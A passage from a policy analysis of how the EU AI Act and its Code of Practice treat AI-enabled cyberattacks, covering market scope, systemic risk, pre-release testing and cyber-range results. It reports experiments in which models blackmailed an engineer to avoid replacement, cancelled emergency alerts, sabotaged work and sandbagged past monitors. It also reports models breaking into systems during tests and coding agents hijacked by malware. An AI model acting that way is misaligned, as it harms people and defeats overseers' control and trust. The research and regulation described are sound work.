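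Nobody can cut off access to a downloaded model either. Access became a more pressing concern in 2026, when many European organisations could not get Mythos. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive within days of the public release of Fable 5, another powerful model.

European politicians disagree about how to respond. In a debate on 19 May 2026, several members of the European Parliament called for investment in European developers such as Mistral AI. Elena Kountoura, a Greek member, argued that models with offensive cyber capabilities "must not be freely accessible without supervision", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

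Supporters of open release can also argue that it adds little danger when attackers already rent or steal access to better closed models. The recorded cases support this only in part. Attackers got access to Claude, but Anthropic eventually detected them and closed their accounts, which nobody could have done with a downloaded model. And the NCSC found that some attackers already use cheap open models.

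Defenders gain more when they can quickly fix the flaws a model finds. The German Marshall Fund reports that the average time to fix flaws fell by about 47% in 2025, as AI-based scanning became widespread. But an attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated, and many organisations run old software that is hard to fix.

For a model with strong hacking skills, the best compromise is probably to publish the weights only after a wide range of defenders have had time to use the model. The AI Act doesn't require this delay or ban open release. It leaves the provider to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the Commission can challenge that judgement.

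### Claude Mythos and the EU market

A provider's duties also depend on whether it places its model on the EU market. A release counts only if it is part of a commercial activity, though the provider need not charge for the model. The European Commission sets no minimum number of customers, and it lists copying a model onto a customer's own machines as one example of placing it on the market. A release to a few selected companies can therefore count, even if only one of them receives the model in the EU.

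Mythos was the first prominent test of this. Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and decided against a public release. Through Project Glasswing, it instead gave a preview to a small group of mainly American companies and government agencies so they could fix the flaws.

The law firm CMS had little doubt that Mythos was a model with systemic risk, but was unsure whether the EU had any authority over it while Anthropic kept it out of the EU. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release.

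The Commission did not settle the question in its public statements. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said on 17 April 2026 that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU. But according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026), he also said that signing the Code of Practice obliged Anthropic to assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe".

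Regnier was relying on a voluntary commitment, and a company that had not signed the Code, such as Meta or DeepSeek, could have replied that it had made no such promise. In early May, Economic Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis said only that the Commission had met Anthropic and was assessing the implications under EU policies and legislation (Reuters, *European Commission is in contact with Anthropic on Mythos, Dombrovskis says*, 2026). Two weeks later, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, told the Parliament that existing laws, including the AI Act, already provided the legal framework to deal with such models.

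The Commission's guidelines offer further arguments that the Act applied. Under them, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training is complete, and must manage systemic risk from the start of the main training run. If Anthropic intended to sell Mythos in the EU eventually, some of its duties had arguably begun before April. But the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, so those duties are hard to apply to a company that never does.

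Internal use may also bring a model under the rules, because the European Commission considers them to cover use that is essential to a service sold in the EU or that affects people's rights there. If Anthropic had relied on Mythos to run or secure the Claude service it sells to Europeans, the Commission could have argued that the duties already applied.

Before Mythos, lawyers were already debating whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, analysed four readings of the Act that would cover them, along with the main objections. The question became more urgent after the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, because OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the largest confirmed part in it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, used that case to warn companies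 not to assume that the Act does not apply to models they keep in-house.

Anthropic also restricted Mythos 5, a later version, to selected partners. During a misconfigured test, the model reached the open internet and uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The rule that treats related versions as one model might also apply. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, which is less powerful than Mythos 5 and has stronger safeguards. If both came from the same main training run, they would count as a single model under the Commission's approach, and selling Fable 5 in the EU would have placed that model on the market. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rule applies because Anthropic has not published the necessary technical details.

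In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to the technology news site Techzine. Although this gave an EU body access to the model, letting a public agency test it may not be a commercial activity.

All these arguments depend on where and how the company uses or supplies its model, but an attacker can be anywhere. CMS raised the case of a model that its developer blocks in the EU but someone else uses to hack European computers. The Act covers AI systems whose output is used in the EU, but the firm found it unclear whether this would cover such a model. If it does not, a company that keeps a model out of the EU market has no duty under the Act to prevent attacks on Europeans.

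## Which kinds of cyber misuse count as a systemic risk

Article 55 covers cyber misuse only when it amounts to a systemic risk, so a provider's duties depend on how the Act defines that term.

### The definition in the AI Act

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and the Code of Practice splits the definition into three conditions. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those at the level of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The European Commission's *Article 3* also defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The harm only has to be reasonably foreseeable, so a provider can't wait for the first serious attack before assessing the risk.

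The first condition is hard to apply to cyberattacks, because people were breaking into computers long before AI models existed. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter interpreted it as referring to the danger that the most advanced models add. In their statement, which accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they call this the core of the definition. They had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they urged the Commission to enforce them only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

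In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) consider that approach too narrow because less advanced models can also cause widespread harm. Financial regulators have long used "systemic risk" to describe how one failure sets off others, which depends more on the links between institutions than on the strength of any one of them. The paper proposes judging systemic risk by the scale of the damage, whether society suffers more than the sum of individual losses, whether the harm is reversible, and how unpredictably it spreads. By those criteria, a mediocre model could pose a systemic risk if thousands of criminals used it against poorly protected hospitals.

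The wording of the Act supports the drafters' reading, but that reading gives providers a convenient argument. Attackers in most of the recorded cases exploited familiar weaknesses, so a provider could claim that an older model would have helped them just as much. If so, the risk is not specific to the newest models, no matter how many break-ins their users carry out.

The second condition, impact on the EU market, is easiest to see in finance. The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors the stability of the EU's financial system, warned that AI-enabled attacks could become a systemic problem because financial firms are closely linked to each other and to other sectors. For example, an attack on one payment processor could stop payments at banks that were not attacked themselves. The board also expects attackers to obtain models as capable as those now reserved for defenders,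 through leaks, theft, open release or their own development.

The third condition is harder to interpret because the Act does not define "value chain". If the term means only the chain from a model's provider to the companies that build products on it, then the ability to hack spreads along the chain, since each product may pass it on to its users. But the damage mostly spreads by other routes, such as shared software and stolen passwords. A provider could argue that the spread of damage by these routes does not count.

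Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists offensive cyber capabilities among the risks that need attention, along with intentional misuse and interference with critical infrastructure. It also describes chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties of their own. Recital 110 also does not specify how large an attack must be to count as a systemic risk.

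Commentators disagree about how far the Act covers misuse. *Risk without borders*, an analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, concludes that AI-enabled cyberattacks fall largely outside the Act. It argues that lawmakers left them out partly on purpose, because hacking was already a crime. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, agree that the Act addresses misuse relatively little, but they found that the Code requires extensive measures to prevent it. Their paper is the better guide to what the leading providers have to do, because most of those providers have signed the Code.

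### What the Code means by cyber offence

The Code defines cyber offence as the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can create this risk if it significantly lowers the barriers to entry for attackers or significantly increases the harm they can do. The Code's examples are discovering vulnerabilities automatically, writing code to exploit them, using a model during an operation, and scaling up attacks.

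An attack apparently has to be both large-scale and sophisticated, but the Code's glossary defines neither term. If "sophisticated" means the attacker used new techniques, few of the recorded attacks qualify. If it also covers a well-coordinated operation that used ordinary techniques, the espionage campaign of 2025 easily qualifies.

It is also unclear whether the second sentence widens the first. If it does not, a model that lowers barriers matters only if it lets new people carry out large and sophisticated attacks. The campaign by the lone activist who attacked 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations with Claude's help may have been too modest to count. If the second sentence does widen the first, it is enough that the model made it possible for one person to attack dozens of targets.

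When the definitions leave room for doubt, signatories to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* interpret them in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. This supports the broader reading when many unskilled people could do serious damage, such as shutting down hospitals, but it gives no reason to include petty crime.

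The definition also provides no baseline for "significantly". A provider may find a large difference if it compares an attacker using its model with one working without AI, but almost none if it compares its model with competing models and free hacking tools. Using the second comparison, every provider could find that its own model made little difference, even if together their models had made attacks much easier.

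The Code also does not specify which capabilities lead to which risk, as *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a study of whether standard AI tests can support compliance with the Act, observed. The study's experts had to link capabilities to risks themselves, and they treated knowledge of vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as the first step towards cyber offence. The Code does list possible sources of systemic risk in general, and several are relevant to hacking, including a model's ability to work autonomously, its access to tools, how easily users can remove its safeguards, and the number and motivation of likely attackers.

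### Why signatories cannot leave it out

Signatories to the Code list the risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and then decide which of these are systemic. They must also include the four systemic risks that the Code specifies. Cyber offence is one of the four, so a signatory cannot drop it even if its model is no better at hacking than a competitor's.

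The signatory must then write scenarios for how the risk might materialise and analyse the risk. It may conclude that the risk is acceptable only after completing both steps. The Code requires the number of scenarios and their level of detail to be "appropriate" but otherwise leaves them to the signatory. A signatory could therefore write a detailed scenario about an attack on a power grid and none about extortion.

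The first route can cover forms of misuse that fall outside cyber offence. The examples that signatories must consider include risks to privacy, economic security and critical sectors, and risks from illegal content. A provider whose model proved very useful to blackmailers might have to list extortion as a separate systemic risk, if extortion met the three conditions.

### How each kind of misuse fits

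A provider assesses systemic risk for a model as a whole, so it has to consider what all the model's users might do with it. A single attack may be too small to matter to the EU market and still be evidence that many people could do the same. The table applies the Code's definition and the Act's conditions to the main kinds of misuse. No court or regulator has ruled on these examples, so the last column is this report's own assessment.

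| Kind of misuse | Large-scale and sophisticated? | Lower barriers or greater impact? | Significant effect that can spread? | Systemic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion campaign against many organisations | Yes, if the model coordinates many steps and targets | Both | Yes, if it reaches important services or many companies | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack through widely used software | Large-scale, though the method may be simple | Greater impact, because one break-in reaches many victims | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
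| Break-in at an operator of critical infrastructure | One target, but the Code expressly includes critical systems | Greater impact | Yes, if other services depend on the operator | Probably |
| Automated extortion of many organisations | Depends on the number of victims and how the attacker gets the data | Both | Depends on who the victims are | Possibly |
| Break-in at one ordinary company | No | Perhaps lower barriers | Rarely | No |
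| Blackmail of one person | No | Perhaps lower barriers | No | No |

The Code's reference to scaling up attacks describes supply-chain attacks well, though the Code does not name them. The attackers who tampered with Nx reached thousands of accounts by compromising one project. The Code also treats it as a sign of systemic risk when a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm, or when one harm sets off others. A model that could find and exploit a weakness in a popular software project would therefore raise this risk, even if the exploit was simple. But the Nx attackers used AI agents only to search for files, and a model with just that ability adds far less to the risk.

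Extortion is the most difficult case. If all 17 organisations in the Claude Code case had received demands in the range that Anthropic reported, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million, far too little to affect the EU market. But one person did this in about a month, and a thousand people working at the same rate would reach 17,000 organisations. The victims also included healthcare providers and emergency services, where leaked records or disrupted work can harm the public. A provider that takes the good-faith rule seriously should include such a scenario.

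Blackmail of one person does not count as a systemic risk, even though it can ruin the victim's life. Using a chatbot to write threats to a former partner is not a cyberattack unless the blackmailer broke into an account to get the material. The Elcano Royal Institute suggests that the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities relates indirectly to blackmail. But that ban concerns vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, which most blackmailers do not need to exploit.

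### Attacks on software and tampering with models

"Supply-chain threat" can mean two things in discussions of AI. It can mean tampering with ordinary software that other people rely on, as attackers did in the Nx case. It can also mean tampering with an AI model or its training data. In data poisoning, an attacker might plant documents on the web in the hope that a developer will train a model on them and that the model will misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. An attacker with access to the developer's systems could alter the model's weights directly.

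Using a model to attack software creates a risk of cyber offence, which the provider must assess and mitigate. Tampering targets the model itself, so the main safeguard is a different duty, which requires the provider to protect the model and its infrastructure. The Code also suggests that providers review training data for signs of poisoning when they gather information about a risk.

The Elcano Royal Institute draws a similar distinction between malicious use, in which someone employs AI to cause harm, and malicious abuse, in which someone exploits a weakness in an AI system. Some attacks involve both. The Nx malware exploited coding agents that would follow its instructions, then used them against their owners. A poisoned coding model could also insert hidden flaws into the programs it writes, and thousands of companies might install those programs. The provider would then have to consider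 both the security of its model and the harm the model could do to others.

### Extortion by people and blackmail by models

"AI blackmail" also has two meanings. In the recorded cases, people used a model to extort money, but much of the public discussion is about experiments in which models chose blackmail themselves.

The best-known experiments come from Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", its name for when a model working as an agent takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* that the researchers first placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company with access to its emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The model could accept its replacement or threaten to expose the affair.

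Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in scenarios of this kind. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In a more extreme version, most of the models cancelled an emergency alert, which led to an executive's death.

The researchers deliberately left the models a choice between failure and harm, and acknowledged that real situations usually offer other options, so these figures do not measure how often models would blackmail people in ordinary use. Models from competing companies shared the same weakness, which makes a fault in one company's training an unlikely explanation.

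Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has chosen blackmail in this test. The company traced earlier models' blackmail to gaps in its safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and did not cover tool use. In the longer *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction.

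How Anthropic fixed the problem affects how much the new scores mean. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The team got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. This improvement is more likely to carry over to new situations because those conversations were nothing like the tests.

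Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 almost never used blackmail, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a good score on a test the provider has trained its model for.

A small outside replication had a similar result. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail scenario and one about corporate espionage on four newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. None of them took the harmful action in 48 runs. Only 24 of the runs tested blackmail, and even if all 24 had been equally informative, a true blackmail rate of up to about 12% could still have produced no cases. In more than half of these, the model's answer broke off before it stated a final decision, although its reasoning was already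 heading towards refusal. According to the paper, developers have probably trained their models to refuse these widely publicised scenarios, and a real test would need less familiar ones.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for other problems in new settings. They tested models from six developers, and some models secretly sabotaged work they objected to or helped a user conceal fraud. These tests were also simulations, and the team had searched for situations likely to produce failures.

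Under the Code, a model that blackmails someone on its own initiative falls under loss of control, which covers risks from models that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down. The Code mentions deception and resistance to changes in a model's goals under this category. Extortion by a person using an obedient model can only count as cyber offence, or as a further risk that the provider identifies itself. Signatories must assess both loss of control and cyber offence, but a good result in one is little evidence about the other, because a model that never blackmails anyone on its own may still write an effective ransom note for a customer who claims to be a security tester.

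Real break-ins by models also fall mainly under loss of control. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It found three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after these disclosures.

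### Criminal law and the attacker

Criminal law covers attacks too small to count as a systemic risk. The EU's main instrument is Directive 2013/40/EU on attacks against information systems. It requires member states to punish people who intentionally and without permission break into a system, disrupt it, damage its data or intercept private transmissions. For most of these offences, the maximum sentence must be at least two years in prison. For disrupting systems or damaging data, it must be at least five years if a criminal organisation is responsible, the damage is serious or the target is critical infrastructure.

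The Budapest Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2001, covers similar offences and has roughly 80 members, including the United States and Japan. Russia and China have not joined. The treaty commits its members to help one another preserve and obtain electronic evidence, which is useful when an attacker is in one country, the victims are in another and an American company holds the record of the attacker's requests to a model.

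Extortion is mainly a matter for national law. Germany punishes the basic offence with up to five years in prison. France has a separate offence of *chantage*, which covers threats to reveal facts that would damage someone's honour or reputation, and also carries up to five years. These laws apply even if there is only one victim, and whether the offender wrote the threat or had a model write it.

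These offences seldom apply to the provider, because they require intent. A company that sells a general-purpose model does not intend its customers to commit crimes, and usually doesn't know which of them will try. The directive also makes it an offence to supply hacking tools, but only if the tools are designed or adapted primarily for committing these crimes and the supplier intends them to be used that way. The seller of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, could well be guilty of this offence, but the maker of Claude or ChatGPT would not be. A tool like ARTEX falls between these cases, because its stated purpose is security testing.

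Under the directive, a provider could be guilty of aiding an offence if its staff knew that a customer was attacking someone and deliberately kept helping, but not if they were only careless. The directive is of little use when a model breaks into a system without being instructed to, as in the Hugging Face case, because perhaps no one intended the break-in.

Criminal law also does little against attackers whom the police cannot identify or reach. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that prosecution deters less as AI makes crime easier and more tempting, which strengthens the case for giving providers their own duties.

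### Liability and the victim

Victims could in principle sue the provider for compensation. The AI Act gives them no right to compensation, so they would generally have to rely on national law and prove that the provider was at fault and that this fault caused their loss. Both are hard to prove when a criminal deliberately caused the damage and the provider holds most of the evidence. The provider can also argue that the attacker would otherwise have used another model.

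The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make such claims easier. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases could have presumed a link between a company's fault and its AI system's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. General-purpose models are not high-risk systems in themselves, so the disclosure rule would have done little to help most victims of cyber misuse. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, and did so that October.

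The EU's new Product Liability Directive has become law. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims do not have to prove fault, but they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. A criminal's involvement does not by itself reduce a company's liability.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain harms, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. A company that pays a ransom cannot use the directive to recover the money. A patient injured when an attack shuts down a hospital might have a claim, but would have to convince a court that the model was defective because it had helped a criminal who lied to it.

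## Testing and safeguards required before release

Compensation reaches a victim long after an attack, if at all, but Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to act before release. They must work out what attackers could do with a model and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice breaks this work into steps. To illustrate them, this section uses a hypothetical provider that has signed the Code and whose new model writes excellent software and can work for hours without help.

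### From scenarios to a decision

Under Measure 2.2 of the European Commission's Code, the provider starts by writing risk scenarios. In one, a few criminals with little training use the model to break into hospitals and demand ransoms. In another, an experienced group uses it to find a flaw in a popular software library and attacks everyone who has installed it. A useful scenario specifies the attackers' skill, money and tools, because the provider will later have to match their efforts in its tests.

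The provider also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks, forecasts and interviews with experts. Anthropic's published cases would be a good starting point. The provider then tests the model under Measure 3.2, using methods at least as good as the state of the art. Some of the testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find abilities they had not thought to look for.

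Test scores do not show how much harm would follow, so Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require the provider to model how each scenario might unfold and to estimate its probability and severity. Suppose that 200 criminal groups attack hospitals each year, 5% of them succeed, and each success costs €2 million:

200 × 0.05 × €2 million = €20 million a year

If the model raises the success rate to 15%, the expected cost rises to €60 million. If easier attacks also attract another 200 groups, the cost reaches €120 million. The expected cost therefore depends heavily on the number of new groups, which no hacking test measures.

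The Code lets a provider express its estimate as a range of probabilities and costs, a combination such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or a single word such as "moderate", though a single word gives the AI Office very little to check.

Under Measure 4.1, the provider must then compare the model with its risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A provider must use tiers for cyber offence, though for some other risks it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. Suppose the imaginary provider has set a tier at completing a simulated attack on a well-defended network in at least half of attempts, and the model succeeds in 4 out of 10. That is below the tier, but with so few attempts the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 74%.

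The Code requires a safety margin to allow for such doubts, including possible improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that attackers might get around. The Code does not say how large the margin should be. A cautious provider might treat the tier as reached once the model succeeds in a quarter of its attempts.

Under Measure 4.2, the provider may develop the model further, use it internally or sell it only if it judges the risk acceptable. If it does not, or if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, it must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The imaginary provider might give the model to security teams first, or release it with a filter that blocks requests for exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw).

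The provider explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. The report must state the conditions under which the provider's reasoning would no longer hold, and compare the risk with and without safeguards. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes a badly designed test harder to hide even when its score is reassuring. Under the Code, the provider makes the decision itself and does not have to wait for the AI Office's approval.

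### What good testing demands

When a model fails a hacking test, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. The Code therefore requires providers to try at least as hard to get results from the model as the attackers in their scenarios would, and to give it the kind of tools it is likely to have in real use. For the imaginary model, that means letting it scan networks, run code and work for many hours. A test in a plain chat window would miss most of what Claude did in the 2025 espionage campaign.

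Testers also need a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a refusal lowers the score without showing that the model is incapable, and an attacker may find a way around it. The provider must test the safeguards separately by having people try to break them. It needs both results, because testing the model without safeguards indicates how bad a failure of the safeguards would be, and trying to break them indicates how likely they are to fail.

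A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code tells providers to minimise this risk, but it is hard to rule out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring. The model was able to underperform without the monitors noticing, but mostly when OpenAI had instructed it to evade them, so the result does not show that it hides its abilities in normal tests. Still, because a model with this ability could be underperforming undetected, a low score is weaker evidence that it is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

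The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, had only four days for one of its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, from 10 to 13 November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its own safety report on the model on 17 November. The institute had already spent five months preparing the test, and the model passed it every time, so extra weeks would hardly have changed the main finding. If the model had failed, however, four days of testing would have been weak evidence that it was safe.

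Qualified external evaluators, as well as the provider's own staff, must test the model. The evaluators need expertise in hacking and model testing, and the provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission. A provider can go ahead without external evaluators if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few people can test the most capable models for hacking ability, so providers may well need this exception.

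### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

Providers can also skip external evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. A typical case would be a smaller, cheaper version of a model that the provider has already assessed. The provider compares the two models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for the exemption on biological weapons but not on cyber offence.

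To qualify with respect to cyber offence, the new model must not create any materially different attack scenario that the provider can reasonably foresee. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. Finally, the provider must not know of anything else about the new model, such as better tools or weaker safeguards, that suggests a material increase in risk. This last condition matters because a lightweight benchmark can easily miss what a model can do with a network scanner and many hours to work.

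The reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but the Code also accepts models that were on the market before its publication in July 2025. In either case, the provider must know enough about the model and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The model that a criminal used to blackmail 17 organisations was already on the market in June 2025, so it meets the date requirement. A provider that wanted to use it as a reference would have to explain why those attacks did not give reasonable grounds to think its risks were unacceptable.

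If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessment it skipped. That is a long time given how quickly the leading models are improving at hacking.

### How testers measure hacking ability

The simplest tests give a model a single challenge, such as exploiting a known flaw in a program. Testers can run hundreds of these cheaply and score them automatically, but the results do not show whether a model can combine the steps of a real attack, recover from mistakes and remember what it has already tried.

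Cyber ranges are simulated company networks used to test whether a model that starts with limited access can work its way through to a target. They are slow to build, and most leave out the people who would normally defend the network.

Testers can also ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software. This produces direct evidence of a dangerous skill, and the software's makers can fix whatever flaws the model finds. But finding a flaw is only the start of an attack, and most attackers in the recorded cases did not need a previously unknown flaw.

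In a study of human uplift, researchers give the same task to people with and without access to the model. Such a study comes closest to answering the Code's question of whether a model lowers the barriers for attackers, but it needs many volunteers. Suppose 20% of 25 beginners succeed without the model and 48% of another 25 succeed with it. The measured difference is 28 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 53. The provider may release a better model before the researchers have recruited enough people for a precise estimate.

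None of these methods, as testers usually apply them, covers much of what Claude did for the extortionist in 2025, which included reading stolen financial records, setting ransoms and writing threats. A model could get reassuring results on break-in tests and still be very useful for blackmail. The provider would need to test for blackmail separately, perhaps with invented company files.

### Recent results

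The UK institute has published results from several ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on industrial control systems. "Zero Energy", built with the security firm SpecterOps, is the institute's hardest range so far. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

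| Range | Model | Attempts in which the model completed the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
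| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The figures for the first two ranges come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* and may understate what the models could do. The AI Security Institute limited each attempt by the early version of Mythos Preview to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress as it approached the limit. That version failed on Cooling Tower, but the institute warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network.

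GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than 11 weeks earlier. Constantin also reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before.

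The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points to two other limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team matters because the NCSC has found current AI attack tools easy to detect, and defenders would have had at least five hours to notice the attack, though many organisations have nobody watching at night.

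Irregular, an external company that tests models for security risks, evaluated GPT-6 Astra with its FrontierCyber suite, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of Easy, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard challenges, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any Elite challenges. GPT-6 Astra's higher score on Hard challenges than on Medium ones suggests that people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to which tasks a model will fail. In a separate test of complete attacks, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27%.

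OpenAI has also made GPT-6 Cyber, a version for security work. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI said the model had reproduced 1,724 known Linux flaws and written working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as serious. These figures come from OpenAI's own tests, but Mozilla's fixes are good evidence that the browser flaws were real.

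Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes their overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any models the company had released. Mythos 5.1 did much better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the report. This kind of comparison helps Anthropic decide whether a new model needs stronger safeguards than the last one. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether the risk is acceptable, because comparing a model with its predecessor doesn't establish how dangerous either one is.

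Tests also become less useful as models improve. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The UK institute's head, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer". If a provider's risk tiers refer to a particular test, its next model may get full marks, and the provider would then be unable to tell how far the model exceeds the tier.

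### The companies' own thresholds

OpenAI has published the clearest cyber threshold of the three leading American developers. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, has levels called High and Critical. Under the framework, a model is Critical if, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

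On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this conclusion on test results from the previous few days and on expert assessments. OpenAI confirmed the rating when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Its framework also requires safeguards for using a Critical model inside the company, so OpenAI restricted Astra's internal use at first and required the model to pass alignment tests before more staff could use it as a coding agent.

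OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that informed its Critical assessment from those included only as additional information, which helps outsiders see which results affected the decision. The UK institute said its own results supported the rating.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework bases its cyberattack threshold on how much a model helps attackers. In the February 2025 version, a model reached the threshold if it cut the cost or resources of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. In September 2025 Google replaced this with a broader test of whether the model helps enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The older threshold is easier to measure, though a tester would still have to estimate what an attack costs without the model. Google also sets a lower early-warning level, which works like the Code's safety margin. It reported in 2025 that Gemini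 2.5 Pro had crossed that level for cyberattacks.

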